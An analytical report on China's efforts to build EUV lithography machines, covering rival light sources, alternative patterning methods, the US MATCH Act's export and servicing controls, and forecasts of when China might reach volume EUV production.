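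The prototype makes plasma from tiny metal droplets with a 1,000 W laser that fires up to 20,000 times a second. Langdao says it emits more than 15 W of EUV and can run continuously for over 100 hours. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either claim, and the machine was switched off at the fair, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Langdao also says that 90 percent of the components are Chinese, but not whether that is by number or by value.

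Langdao hasn't said where it measured the 15 W. Tom's Hardware presumes it was at the plasma, and the company's other figures support this. A 1,000 W laser with a conversion efficiency of just over 2 percent makes about 20 W of usable light. Three-quarters of that light would have to reach the intermediate focus to give 15 W there, whereas about 19 percent does in ASML's 250 W source.

With the same 19 percent, Langdao's source would deliver 2.9 W to the intermediate focus. The NXE:3400C spends about 11 seconds exposing each wafer with 250 W at a dose of 20, and about 10 seconds on everything else. With 2.9 W, the exposure would take

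11 seconds × 250 W / 2.9 W = about 950 seconds

Adding the other 10 seconds gives 16 minutes per wafer, or 3.8 wafers an hour. That assumes both a collector and a scanner as good as ASML's, and Langdao hasn't shown a complete collector. Less generous assumptions give lower figures:

| Source and assumptions | Power at intermediate focus | Wafers per hour at a dose of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao, with ASML's collector and scanner | 2.9 W | 3.8 |
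| Langdao, if only 10 percent of the light reaches the scanner | 1.5 W | 2.0 |
| Langdao, with ASML's collector but mirrors that reflect 60 percent instead of 70 | 2.9 W | 0.7 |
| ASML's NXE:3400C | about 250 W | 170 |

At the higher dose ASML uses to rate its current machine, the best case falls to 2.5 wafers an hour, compared with 220 for that machine.

To match the 250 W source at an efficiency of 2 percent, Langdao would need a laser of about 64 kilowatts, three times as powerful as the one ASML used. It therefore has to improve its efficiency as well as its laser. Its figures look more like those of a solid-state source that ETH Zurich built for inspection than those of a carbon dioxide laser, which Tom's Hardware presumes Langdao uses. The ETH Zurich source made 23 W of EUV from 1,300 W of laser power, according to a 2021 talk cited by Hu and colleagues. If Langdao is using a similar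 laser, it can't just buy a larger version, because solid-state lasers of this kind have only reached the kilowatt range.

Langdao is also working on a more powerful source, the FlintMicro, but has shown only that the principle works and hasn't disclosed its output. Staff at the fair said mass production would take three to five years, or until 2029 to 2031. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's supplier Cymer took about six years to get from 11 W to between 125 and 150 W, and the 11 W was already the power at the intermediate focus.

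Ahn Jin-ho, the EUV specialist at Hanyang University, compares the prototype to the work of Esol, a South Korean company that develops EUV sources for inspection. He told Jo that Esol had made EUV light in its own way and printed a pattern with it, but that this meant little for commercial chip production.

Like EUVIC's prototype, Langdao's source already looks useful for inspection and for developing resists. An inspection tool examines a tiny area at a time, so its source needs to be small and bright more than powerful. Langdao claims a brightness of 100 W per square millimetre per steradian (a unit of solid angle). A source from the Japanese company Gigaphoton reached 120, according to *Development progress of Gigaphoton's LPP EUV light source for inspection systems* (2024), and ran for 1,500 hours.

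Langdao's figures, however, are not quite consistent. The company describes a plasma 60 micrometres wide. If that plasma emitted 15 W evenly over a half-sphere, its brightness would be about 840, not 100. Perhaps Langdao measured the brightness at a lower pulse rate or after some light had been lost.

### A strong Japanese source without a scanner

Gigaphoton has also built a source powerful enough for a production scanner. *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues, 2022) reports long-term operation at more than 270 W, using a carbon dioxide laser of over 25 kW developed with Mitsubishi Electric. In tests at about 125 W, the collector lost less than 0.15 percent of its reflectivity per billion pulses, about as little as ASML had achieved by 2019.

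But Gigaphoton had nobody to sell its EUV light source to, because ASML had owned the light-source maker Cymer since 2013, and Nikon and Canon had given up on EUV. Mizoguchi (2025) writes that Gigaphoton is now turning the technology into a source for mask inspection.

Langdao has better prospects of finding a customer, since the Chinese government wants a complete EUV machine and SMIC's investment arm already owns part of Langdao. Japan's cooperation with the export controls is also already important, because Gigaphoton may have the know-how that would most help a Chinese light source, among companies outside ASML's group.

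### Particle accelerators

Electrons travelling at nearly the speed of light emit light when a row of magnets makes them wiggle from side to side. The wavelength follows from

wavelength = magnet period / (2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

where the magnet period is the length of one wiggle, γ is the electron's energy as a multiple of its energy at rest, and K depends on the strength of the magnets. With a period of 3 cm and a K of 1, making 13.5 nm light requires a γ of about 1,290, or 660 million electronvolts. That takes an accelerator much too large to fit inside a scanner.

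Randomly spaced electrons emit little light because their waves mostly don't line up. If the electrons travel in slices much thinner than one wavelength, the waves reinforce one another, and doubling the number of electrons in a slice quadruples the power. In a free-electron laser, the light itself pushes the electrons into slices as they pass through a long row of magnets. Steady-state microbunching, the method Tsinghua University is pursuing, would instead form the slices with a conventional laser and keep them circulating in a ring.

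In 2021 Tsinghua physicists and German colleagues reported a first test of steady-state microbunching, a proposed way to make EUV light from electrons circulating in a storage ring. At a ring in Berlin, a laser with a wavelength of 1,064 nm created a pattern in the electrons, and the pattern survived one lap. Making EUV light would take a pattern about 80 times finer that lasts lap after lap. AI Futures Project calls the approach China's most developed alternative to ASML's kind of source and says a test site in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing, has reportedly received funding. The amount doesn't seem to be public.

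A ring could supply several scanners and would need no tin, so it would avoid the problem of dirty collectors. A very strong source could also make up for mirrors that absorb too much light. If each mirror reflected 60 percent instead of 70, a 1,000 W source would put as much light on the wafer as a 180 W source does in ASML's machine. But extra power can't correct the blur from a misshapen mirror, so the ring wouldn't remove what is probably China's biggest obstacle.

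The American company xLight is developing a free-electron laser for ASML's scanners. It raised $40 million in July 2025 and wants a working prototype by 2028 (van Gerven, 2025, *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source*). In December 2025 the US Commerce Department announced plans to invest up to $150 million for a stake in the company. Bits&Chips' *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* reports that one accelerator would supply twenty or more scanners.

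ASML is giving xLight basic support but believes its own sources can meet the industry's needs. It argues that above 1,000 W, the speed of the stages and the sensitivity of the resist become the limits. Sharing a source also means that one failure can stop every scanner. If twenty scanners each have their own source and each source works 90 percent of the time, about two scanners are down on an average day. If they share one source that works 90 percent of the time, the whole fab stops for more than a month a year. So xLight would need a far more reliable source than ASML's, or a second accelerator as a backup.

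### A shorter wavelength, fewer mirrors and X-rays

Russia plans to use light with a wavelength of 11.2 nm. A roadmap from the Institute for Physics of Microstructures in Nizhny Novgorod, which became public in September 2025, sets out three machines:

| Period | Chips | Projection mirrors | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2028 | 40 nm | 2 | more than 5 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 28 nm, perhaps 14 nm | 4 | more than 50 |
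| 2033 to 2036 | below 10 nm | 6 | more than 100 |

The light would come from xenon plasma, which emits strongly around 11 nm and doesn't coat the mirrors with metal as tin does. The shorter wavelength would also make the finest lines 17 percent narrower at the same aperture.

ASML's kind of mirror doesn't work at the Russian design's wavelength of 11.2 nm, because silicon absorbs light with a wavelength shorter than about 12.4 nm. The Russian design uses ruthenium and beryllium instead. The mask blanks would have to change too, and the resists would need testing and probably adjusting, so Russia couldn't rely on products made for ASML's machines. No budget or working scanner seems to be public, and Russia is starting from far behind. The lithography machine that a centre in Zelenograd completed in 2025 is for 350 nm chips, a node that leading chipmakers reached in the mid-1990s.

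A Japanese proposal would use fewer mirrors so that more of the light from a weak source reaches the wafer. In 2024 Shintake, a physicist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, designed a scanner with only four mirrors between the source and the wafer, two of them in the projection optics. If the four mirrors and the mask each reflect 65 percent of the light, 11.6 percent reaches the wafer, about 13 times as much as with ten mirrors and a mask. Shintake calculates that the scanner could print 100 wafers an hour with a 20 W source.

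This could help China more than it helps ASML, which already has strong sources and excellent mirrors. By the same calculation, Langdao's 2.9 W would be enough to print about 44 wafers an hour in such a machine. The Changchun institute has already built a two-mirror EUV system, the one that printed 32 nm lines in 2017.

But two mirrors can't keep a large image sharp at a high aperture. Shintake's design has an aperture of 0.2 over a field 20 mm wide, or 0.3 over 10 mm, while ASML's standard machine has 0.33 over 26 mm. At 0.2 the half-pitch would be about 22 nm, much better than immersion DUV, but the largest AI chips wouldn't fit in the 20 mm field. Nobody has built the scanner, and its mirrors would still have to be accurate to a fraction of a nanometre.

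The San Francisco start-up Substrate wants to replace EUV with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It raised $100 million in October 2025, at a valuation of more than $1 billion, and has published images of features about 12 nm wide. It plans to build complete lithography machines, use them in its own American fabs, and start production around 2028.

Substrate doesn't seem to have published throughput or yield figures, or publicly shown a working chip. Going from printing fine lines to production in a few years would be far faster than ASML managed with EUV, and Substrate also has to learn to run a fab. AI Futures Project describes Substrate as more speculative than xLight and notes that researchers explored X-ray lithography in the 1990s.

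### Stamping the pattern instead

Canon's nanoimprint machine puts droplets of liquid resist on the wafer, presses a quartz template into them, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. Because the template sets the size of the features, the machine needs neither EUV light nor a projection lens. Canon advertises 14 nm lines, about as fine as those of a standard EUV scanner.

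Nanoimprint does not shrink the pattern, so a 14 nm line on the wafer needs a 14 nm line on the template, compared with 56 nm on a mask for an ordinary EUV scanner. The template also touches the resist, so a particle between them can damage both, and a damaged template then repeats the defect across the wafer. Aligning each layer while pressing the template onto the wafer is also difficult. Memory makers can tolerate some defects by building in spare cells, which is why nanoimprint suits memory better than large AI chips.

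Canon launched the machine in 2023 and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. Canon needs a Japanese licence to export it, because the Wassenaar list covers imprint machines that can make features of 45 nm or less, so China can't easily use it to get around the controls. China is developing its own version, and in August 2025 the Hangzhou company Prinano said it had delivered a nanoimprint machine capable of lines under 10 nm to a Chinese customer. Like the Xizhi electron-beam tool, a nanoimprint machine can print very fine lines without being able to make advanced processors in volume.

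### What a second supplier would change

Only a few of these projects aim to produce a whole machine:

| Project | What it would supply | What it would still need | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's team, China | research on drive lasers | a complete source and a scanner | state research grants |
| Harbin, China | light source | a Chinese scanner | state research grants |
| Langdao Silex, China | light source | a Chinese scanner | investors including SMIC Capital, amounts not known |
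| Tsinghua ring, China | light source for several scanners | Chinese scanners | reported funding for a test site |
| Utsunomiya and partners, Japan | research on drive lasers | a complete source and a scanner, probably ASML's | public agencies and a foundation |
| xLight, United States | light source for 20 or more scanners | ASML's scanners | $40 million, plus up to $150 million from the US government |
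| Russian roadmap | whole machine | its own masks and perhaps resists | not known |
| Canon, Japan | whole machine, without EUV | templates | not known |
| Substrate, United States | whole machine, without EUV | its own fabs | $100 million |

Denying China a machine works only if every country that makes one refuses to sell it. For EUV scanners, the US government has had to persuade only the Netherlands. If a Japanese company began selling a comparable machine, Japan would have to block sales to China as well, for as long as the policy lasted. Japan has cooperated so far, but a new supplier with few other customers would have a strong reason to lobby for sales to China. Each new supplier would also give China more engineers to recruit and, eventually, more used parts to buy.

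The US government could control an American machine more easily. It could refuse an export licence directly, without working out what share of the parts was American, as it had to in 2019. But it would still need the Netherlands to keep ASML's machines out of China.

A good American alternative to ASML's scanners would improve Washington's bargaining position. The US government could already threaten to withhold the light sources that ASML gets from San Diego, but doing so would also cut off Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which have no other supplier of EUV scanners. The threat would be more credible if they could buy from an American company instead. However, neither xLight nor Substrate plans to sell scanners that compete with ASML's. XLight would only replace one American light source with another, and Substrate wants to keep its machines for its own use.

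Russia's government, unlike those of Japan and the United States, would have little interest in keeping such a machine from Chinese buyers. But Russia's roadmap doesn't reach 100 wafers an hour until the mid-2030s, and a Chinese fab that bought the machine would need masks for a different wavelength. Russian expertise could help China much sooner. Hu and colleagues cite a Russian inspection source with an efficiency of up to 2.8 percent, and a physicist at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute and three co-authors wrote the Guangdong study that simulated a discharge source.

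## The MATCH Act and whether tighter controls speed up Chinese toolmaking

ASML can still sell immersion scanners to some Chinese fabs and repair those it has already sold them. The MATCH Act, a bill that the US Congress may pass in December 2026, would restrict both. ASML argues that this would backfire by making China develop competing machines faster.

### What the bill would restrict

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would require a licence to send an immersion DUV scanner anywhere in China, and officials' policy would be to refuse it. The Dutch government already requires licences for these scanners but still grants some. The countrywide ban would also cover resale inside China, which Dutch rules don't cover. It would extend to tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory chips as well. The ban would exempt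 fabs that foreign companies already run in China.

The Senate bill would impose stricter rules on five companies: SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Existing US production controls apply to individual buildings, but the bill would cover every facility the five companies own. It would also cover every Chinese company that makes or develops chipmaking tools, and any organisation that has a joint research agreement with one of these companies. That probably includes most of the Shenzhen EUV project.

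At these sites the ban would apply to anything the United States can bring under its export rules. The bill's definition includes foreign goods with any American content and those containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. It would probably cover a German vacuum pump with an electronic controller but not a plain steel bearing.

The US government would first ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt the same controls. They would have 150 days, which officials could extend once by up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department could claim jurisdiction over the machines themselves or restrict what foreign companies do with American parts. For example, it could forbid ASML from putting a light source from San Diego into a scanner bound for China.

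A House committee considered a different text in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| New sales | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Servicing | licence, with a policy of denial | licence, with a presumption of denial |
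| Chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

Huawei and Hua Hong wouldn't escape the House version entirely, because it covers any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips.

An administration that wanted to protect a trade deal would also find it much easier to stall under the Senate text than under the House text. The House text requires Commerce to impose controls unless officials certify that every allied supplier has matched them. Under the Senate text, Commerce acts against a country only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security.

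### Its passage since April

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026 (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Senate bill on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House version on 22 April by a vote of 36 to 8 (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026).

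The sponsors then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the US military. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that law, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees called for the final version to include the MATCH Act.

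On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act in the defence package. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve its inclusion, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 5 December the Act was part of the negotiated package, but both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act looks likely to become law.

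The negotiators softened the rules on servicing. Eastland's sources say ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright. Reports differ on the final deadline for allies. *ASML Aktie* (2026), a 4 December article on a German investor site, gives 150 days. The Hindustan Times gives eight months, which matches both the House deadline and the Senate deadline if fully extended.

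If the president signed the law just before Christmas, the United States could start acting alone between May and October 2027, depending on the deadline and any extension. Chinese fabs have probably been adding at least 55 immersion scanners a year, so even without buying faster they could add another 20 to 45 before then, provided the Dutch government kept granting licences.

### Why servicing matters

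Both texts define servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process, in person or remotely, so an ASML engineer would need a licence to help a Chinese fab over the phone. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, explains that ASML's support keeps interruptions short and improves machines already running.

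Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how fast an immersion scanner deteriorates without ASML's support. According to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*, analysts at the broker Bernstein judged in April that the original bill would make existing equipment almost impossible to maintain, but they didn't say how soon machines would stop working.

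Some failures would be sudden, such as a dead laser, which stops a scanner from printing until it is replaced. Others would be gradual, as sensors and optics drift without proper recalibration. A fab making 28 nm chips can tolerate some drift, but multi-patterning leaves very little room for it, so drift would affect SMIC's most advanced chips first. If a scanner's overlay error grew from 2.5 to 3.5 nm, two masks aligned to the same lines would typically be misaligned with each other by 5 nm instead of 3.5, on wires little more than 20 nm wide.

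The closest thing to a test of losing servicing began in October 2022, when the US barred American engineers from servicing machines at advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. SMIC depended on American deposition and etching tools, yet it still shipped a new 7 nm phone chip in 2023 and a denser one in 2025. Either the tools kept working or SMIC found other people to maintain them. This is only partial evidence that SMIC could cope with losing service on its scanners, because scanners are harder to maintain than etching machines and ASML's non-American engineers could mostly keep working on them.

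Independent engineers could probably take over cleaning, mechanical repairs and the replacement of ordinary pumps and electronics. Fabs could also strip some scanners for spare parts. It would be harder to replace laser modules from Cymer or Gigaphoton, realign a lens, or fix software that ASML wrote and controls.

Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by the Hindustan Times, expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna. Aishengna could then hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data. That is plausible and would give Aishengna practical experience it badly needs, but it would get no Zeiss lenses beyond the ones already in those machines.

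SMIC also wouldn't need many fully working scanners to keep Huawei supplied. Huawei's phone and AI chips for 2026 take roughly 12,500 wafers a month. If each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, that is 500,000 a month. A scanner that averages 2,000 wafers a day makes about 60,000 exposures a month, so eight or nine of the perhaps 340 scanners in the country would be enough. SMIC could give those machines its best parts and engineers.

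Growth would be much harder. By the same calculation, China's reported target of 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030 would require more than 330 scanners, nearly all that it has. A ban on new sales would therefore limit how much China can expand, while a ban on servicing would mostly lower the yield of its best chips and slowly reduce its output of ordinary ones.

Requiring a licence for servicing could be more useful to Washington than banning it. A ban would give Chinese fabs every reason to learn to do without ASML, and the United States would have nothing left to threaten them with. It would also remove ASML's engineers from the fabs, where they are among the few outsiders who can see what a machine is being used for. With licences, officials could approve repairs at a 28 nm fab and refuse them at a 7 nm one, though never answering applications would amount to a ban. *ASML, l’Olanda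 respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, published by tradingcenter.it, points out that the value of licensing to ASML depends on which customers and jobs officials approve and how long they take.

### The sponsors

The sponsors' simplest argument is fairness between allies. American toolmakers have faced restrictions at advanced Chinese fabs since 2022, while ASML and Japanese companies could keep selling to some of those fabs. This gap widened in December 2024, when the United States restricted more Chinese fabs. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, presents the bill as a way to close it.

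Sponsors also want to stop chipmakers from buying a machine for an older fab and then moving it to a more advanced one, which is why the bill covers whole companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) quotes Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, as saying that China uses American and allied equipment to modernise its military. The Senate bill also describes the five chipmakers as crucial to Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes, but gives no evidence about particular chips or weapons.

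Congress would also take some decisions away from the president. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original bill would name the five companies in the law itself, so the Commerce Department couldn't drop one of them in a negotiation. Supporters of tighter controls have reason to want this, because the department suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

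*Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, objects to this. It argues that the president bargained with the Dutch to get them to stop the EUV sale in 2019, and that fixed deadlines would leave him with less to offer. But the deadlines would also make a threat more believable. The Dutch backed out of an informal agreement on maintenance after the 2024 election, and they would find it harder to wait out a law.

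### The Dutch government and the European Union

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making the decision for it. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise. On 4 December, Sjoerdsma also rejected the compromise on servicing. If the bill passes, the Dutch government will look for ways to resist its application.

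Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He also denied that European controls had loopholes, dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports. That denial is hard to accept as it stands, since ASML could supply fabs that American companies couldn't. The Dutch government, though, could see this difference as a sovereign decision based on a different judgment of the risk.

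A 3 December article on the same German investor site, also titled *ASML Aktie* (2026), reports that the Dutch want the EU to examine quickly how it could counter a law that reaches into Europe. Since 1996 the EU has had a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. It could add the MATCH Act to the laws the statute covers, but this wouldn't help ASML much if Commerce cut off its American parts, because that order would bind suppliers in California.

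ASML would provide stronger leverage, since Intel and other American chipmakers can't do without its machines. According to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*, Jetten declined to say whether he would use it but didn't rule anything out. Withholding machines or service would also hurt ASML's sales and reputation, so it is probably more useful as a threat.

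Sjoerdsma also complained that the United States was letting very advanced AI chips go to China while restricting its allies. Congress may partly address that complaint, because the defence package also includes a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

### ASML and the other toolmakers

China provided 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, above the roughly 20 percent the company had once forecast. For 2026, ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of total sales of €44 to 45 billion, which would be about €9 billion.

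Servicing is a fairly small part of this. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), summarising the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that the usual estimate of service revenue at risk is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, while all of ASML's Chinese sales could come to $9 billion. JPMorgan expects the bill to cut ASML's total sales by about 10 percent in 2028.

The Hindustan Times notes that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps ASML and other toolmakers ahead. Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan depend on China even more than ASML does. The need to fund research is generally a good argument against giving up a large market, but it is weaker for ASML at the moment. ASML's management says its planned output for 2027 and 2028 won't meet demand, and some chipmakers already want to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML could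 therefore sell at least some of the scanners it withheld from China to other customers. It also spent €4.1 billion on share buybacks in the third quarter of 2026, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to hold back its research soon.

### Beijing

China has called the bill "technological terrorism", though state media make a more legal argument. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) devotes much of its coverage to Dutch and European objections, which lets Beijing present the dispute as one between Washington and its allies.

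In 2026 Beijing adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy punishment if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+. An ASML engineer might then break Chinese law by refusing to repair a scanner, or American law by repairing it. China could also further restrict exports of critical raw materials. However, Sjoerdsma has seen no sign of retaliation against the Netherlands and says Beijing regards the bill as America's doing.

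Chinese leaders' opposition to the MATCH Act is weak evidence that it would hurt the country's toolmakers. They might object less if they expected the bill to strengthen those companies, but they also have to think about SMIC's output over the next few years, and they would probably protest against foreign sanctions whatever the effect.

### The claim that controls backfire

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October that the restrictions would accelerate China's development of competing technology. ASML has a financial interest in this argument, but many people with no such interest make it too. It is true only if fabs that can't buy foreign tools buy Chinese ones, the extra orders make those tools better, and the improvement outweighs whatever the controls take away from Chinese toolmakers. The improvement also has to be one that wouldn't have happened without the controls.

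Chinese fabs turn to local tools when they can't get foreign ones. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The US imposed its broad controls during that period, and SMIC and CXMT have since accepted significant yield losses to try Chinese equipment.

But the Chinese government has also been pushing fabs to buy domestic tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that, under an unpublished rule, chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese, with exceptions for advanced lines where no Chinese tool was good enough. The export controls may have helped bring about this rule, but now that it exists, the Chinese share of equipment should keep rising whatever Congress does. So the MATCH Act would add less new demand for Chinese tools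 than one would expect from the last five years.

Lithography has hardly shared in this rise, because nobody can make Chinese scanners in large numbers. Aishengna planned to make about five immersion scanners in 2026. Even if each sold for roughly $90 million, the price of ASML's, they would bring in about $450 million, or around 5 percent of what ASML expects to earn in China.

The link between more orders and better scanners is less certain, but the history of Chinese lithography supports it. SMEE received state support from 2002 but made little progress while fabs could buy freely from ASML, whereas Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, had an immersion scanner on trial at SMIC within about three years.

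People who doubt that export controls backfire often cite China's early programmes as proof that it wanted its own scanners long before anyone refused to sell it one. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will inevitably build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. If so, selling China more machines won't change its plans. But the early programmes achieved little before export controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers who needed their machines to work.

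Tighter controls would also take away foreign parts and equipment that Chinese toolmakers rely on. Aishengna's scanner contains critical parts from Japan, and the prototypes reportedly use secondhand Zeiss lenses. Both versions of the MATCH Act would cut off Chinese toolmakers directly, and under the House version officials would consider component controls on DUV light sources, optics and lasers. A fab that tests a Chinese scanner also needs good measuring tools and Japanese coating machines. If those become scarce or unreliable, the toolmaker's engineers will find it harder to tell whether their scanner caused a bad wafer.

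Losing the chance to study new ASML scanners matters less, because China already has hundreds it can take apart, and its engineers are doing so.

The measures in the bill would therefore affect effort and results differently:

| Measure | Effort to use and build Chinese tools | Ability to make them work |
|---|---|---|
| No new immersion scanners | rises, but slowly while fabs use up their stockpiles | changes little at first |
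| No servicing by ASML | rises quickly | falls as fabs lose stable machines, but toolmakers gain ASML's former staff |
| No foreign parts for Chinese toolmakers | rises among Chinese parts suppliers | falls at once for machines that need those parts |
| Fewer foreign etching, deposition and measuring tools | rises, most of all where Chinese tools are already good | falls for scanners, which need the other tools around them |

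Most evidence for the argument that tighter controls backfire, such as market shares, subsidies and the number of fabs running trials, measures how hard China is trying. Data on throughput, overlay and yield in daily use would settle the question for lithography, but no Chinese company has published those figures for an immersion scanner.

The argument also depends on the time period. A ban would almost certainly leave China with less immersion capacity in 2030, even if it made Chinese toolmakers work much harder. A ban that blocked 55 immersion scanners a year from mid-2027 to the end of 2030 would keep out about 190 in all. If a Chinese scanner processed 500 wafers a day and an ASML scanner processed 2,000, then to replace them China would need to build about 770 machines beyond those it would have built anyway. Aishengna plans to make about 20 in 2027.

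After that, the balance could change. If the ban brought forward a competitive Chinese scanner from 2035 to 2032, China could spend three extra years adding as many machines as it could build, without needing any from the Netherlands. ASML would lose its Chinese market, and the United States could no longer use the threat of cutting off supply. People who think the next few years matter most for AI can accept that risk more easily than people who expect a long competition.

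EUV is different because China has been unable to buy foreign EUV scanners since 2019, so the MATCH Act can't add much to Chinese fabs' incentive to back a domestic one. But its ban on parts for Chinese tool developers would make it harder to get components for a machine in Shenzhen that runs partly on salvaged and secondhand ones. The bill might still help the EUV effort by encouraging Aishengna and Huawei to train more service engineers, some of whom could later work on EUV. On balance, it would probably slow the effort somewhat if allied governments enforced the controls on parts, which have been the hardest to enforce.

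## Forecasts of when China will make chips with its own EUV machines

Published predictions for a Chinese EUV machine range from 2027 to 2044. Some of that spread reflects disagreement, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events.

### Five milestones

| Milestone for a full-size machine | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light | by 2006 | early 2025 |
| First exposed wafer | by 2006 | no report of one |
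| Working chip | 2008 | official target of 2028 |
| Volume production | 2019 | not reached |
| Volume production with domestic parts only | never | not reached |

The Changchun institute printed 32 nm lines in 2017, but with a small two-mirror system, so they don't count as an exposed wafer here.

ASML's EUV machines took 11 years to go from making test chips to making commercial chips. If China makes a working chip in 2028 and then takes equally long, it will reach volume production in 2039. Forecasts of 2028 and 2039 may therefore be consistent, if the first refers to a working chip and the second to volume production.

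The last milestone is making advanced chips on EUV machines with no foreign parts. No country has done this, and even ASML's machines depend on German mirrors and American light sources. One of Reuters' sources said China's aim is to make advanced chips "on machines that are entirely China-made", but nobody seems to have published a date for that. It will probably come years after ordinary volume production, because fabs will want to keep good foreign parts until Chinese ones are as good.

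### Counting from ASML's history

In June 2026, AI Futures Project and The Substrate published the most explicit forecast. They estimate in two ways when Chinese EUV machines that can make chips at 5 nm or below will enter large-scale commercial use.

The industry method bases China's timeline on how long the whole industry took. The American consortium EUV LLC formed in 1997, and TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 23 years later. Counting 23 years from 2015, when the Made in China 2025 plan made EUV a goal, gives 2038. Counting from 2021, when Huawei took a central role, gives 2044.

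The product method matches the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 to the ASML machine it most resembles, then adds the time ASML needed from that point. AI Futures Project chose the demo tools that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008 over the NXE:3100 of 2010, because the Shenzhen machine relies mainly on foreign parts. ASML's progress from 2006 to 2020 took 14 years, which gives 2039 for China, or 2037 if the count starts in 2008.

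Other defensible choices move the answer a long way:

| Starting point | Years added | Result | Used by AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, when the 02 Special Project began funding chipmaking tools | 23 | 2031 | no |
| 2015, Made in China 2025 | 23 | 2038 | yes |
| 2019, start of the government initiative that Reuters describes | 23 | 2042 | no |
| 2021, Huawei's central role | 23 | 2044 | yes |
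| 2025 prototype, matched to ASML in 2010 | 10 | 2035 | no |
| 2025 prototype, matched to ASML in 2008 | 12 | 2037 | yes |
| 2025 prototype, matched to ASML in 2006 | 14 | 2039 | yes |
| 2025 prototype, matched to ASML in 2001 | 19 | 2044 | no |

Comparing the Shenzhen machine to ASML's in 2006 may overstate China's progress. By then one of ASML's demo tools had printed 35 nm features across the full exposure field, and nobody has reported that the Shenzhen machine has done anything similar. If it first does so in 2028, adding the same 14 years gives a forecast of 2042.

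The 2021 start date gives the latest forecast, 2044, but also implies the fastest progress. If serious work began then and the 2025 prototype really equals a 2006 demo tool, China did in four years what took the industry nine. At that pace, China would complete the remaining 14 years of ASML's path in about six and reach volume production in 2031. With a 2015 start, China took ten years to make the same progress, and the same reasoning gives about 2041. The 2031 date is probably too early, because the salvaged parts and former ASML engineers behind the prototype won't be enough for a production line, but the calculation is a good reason to doubt 2044.

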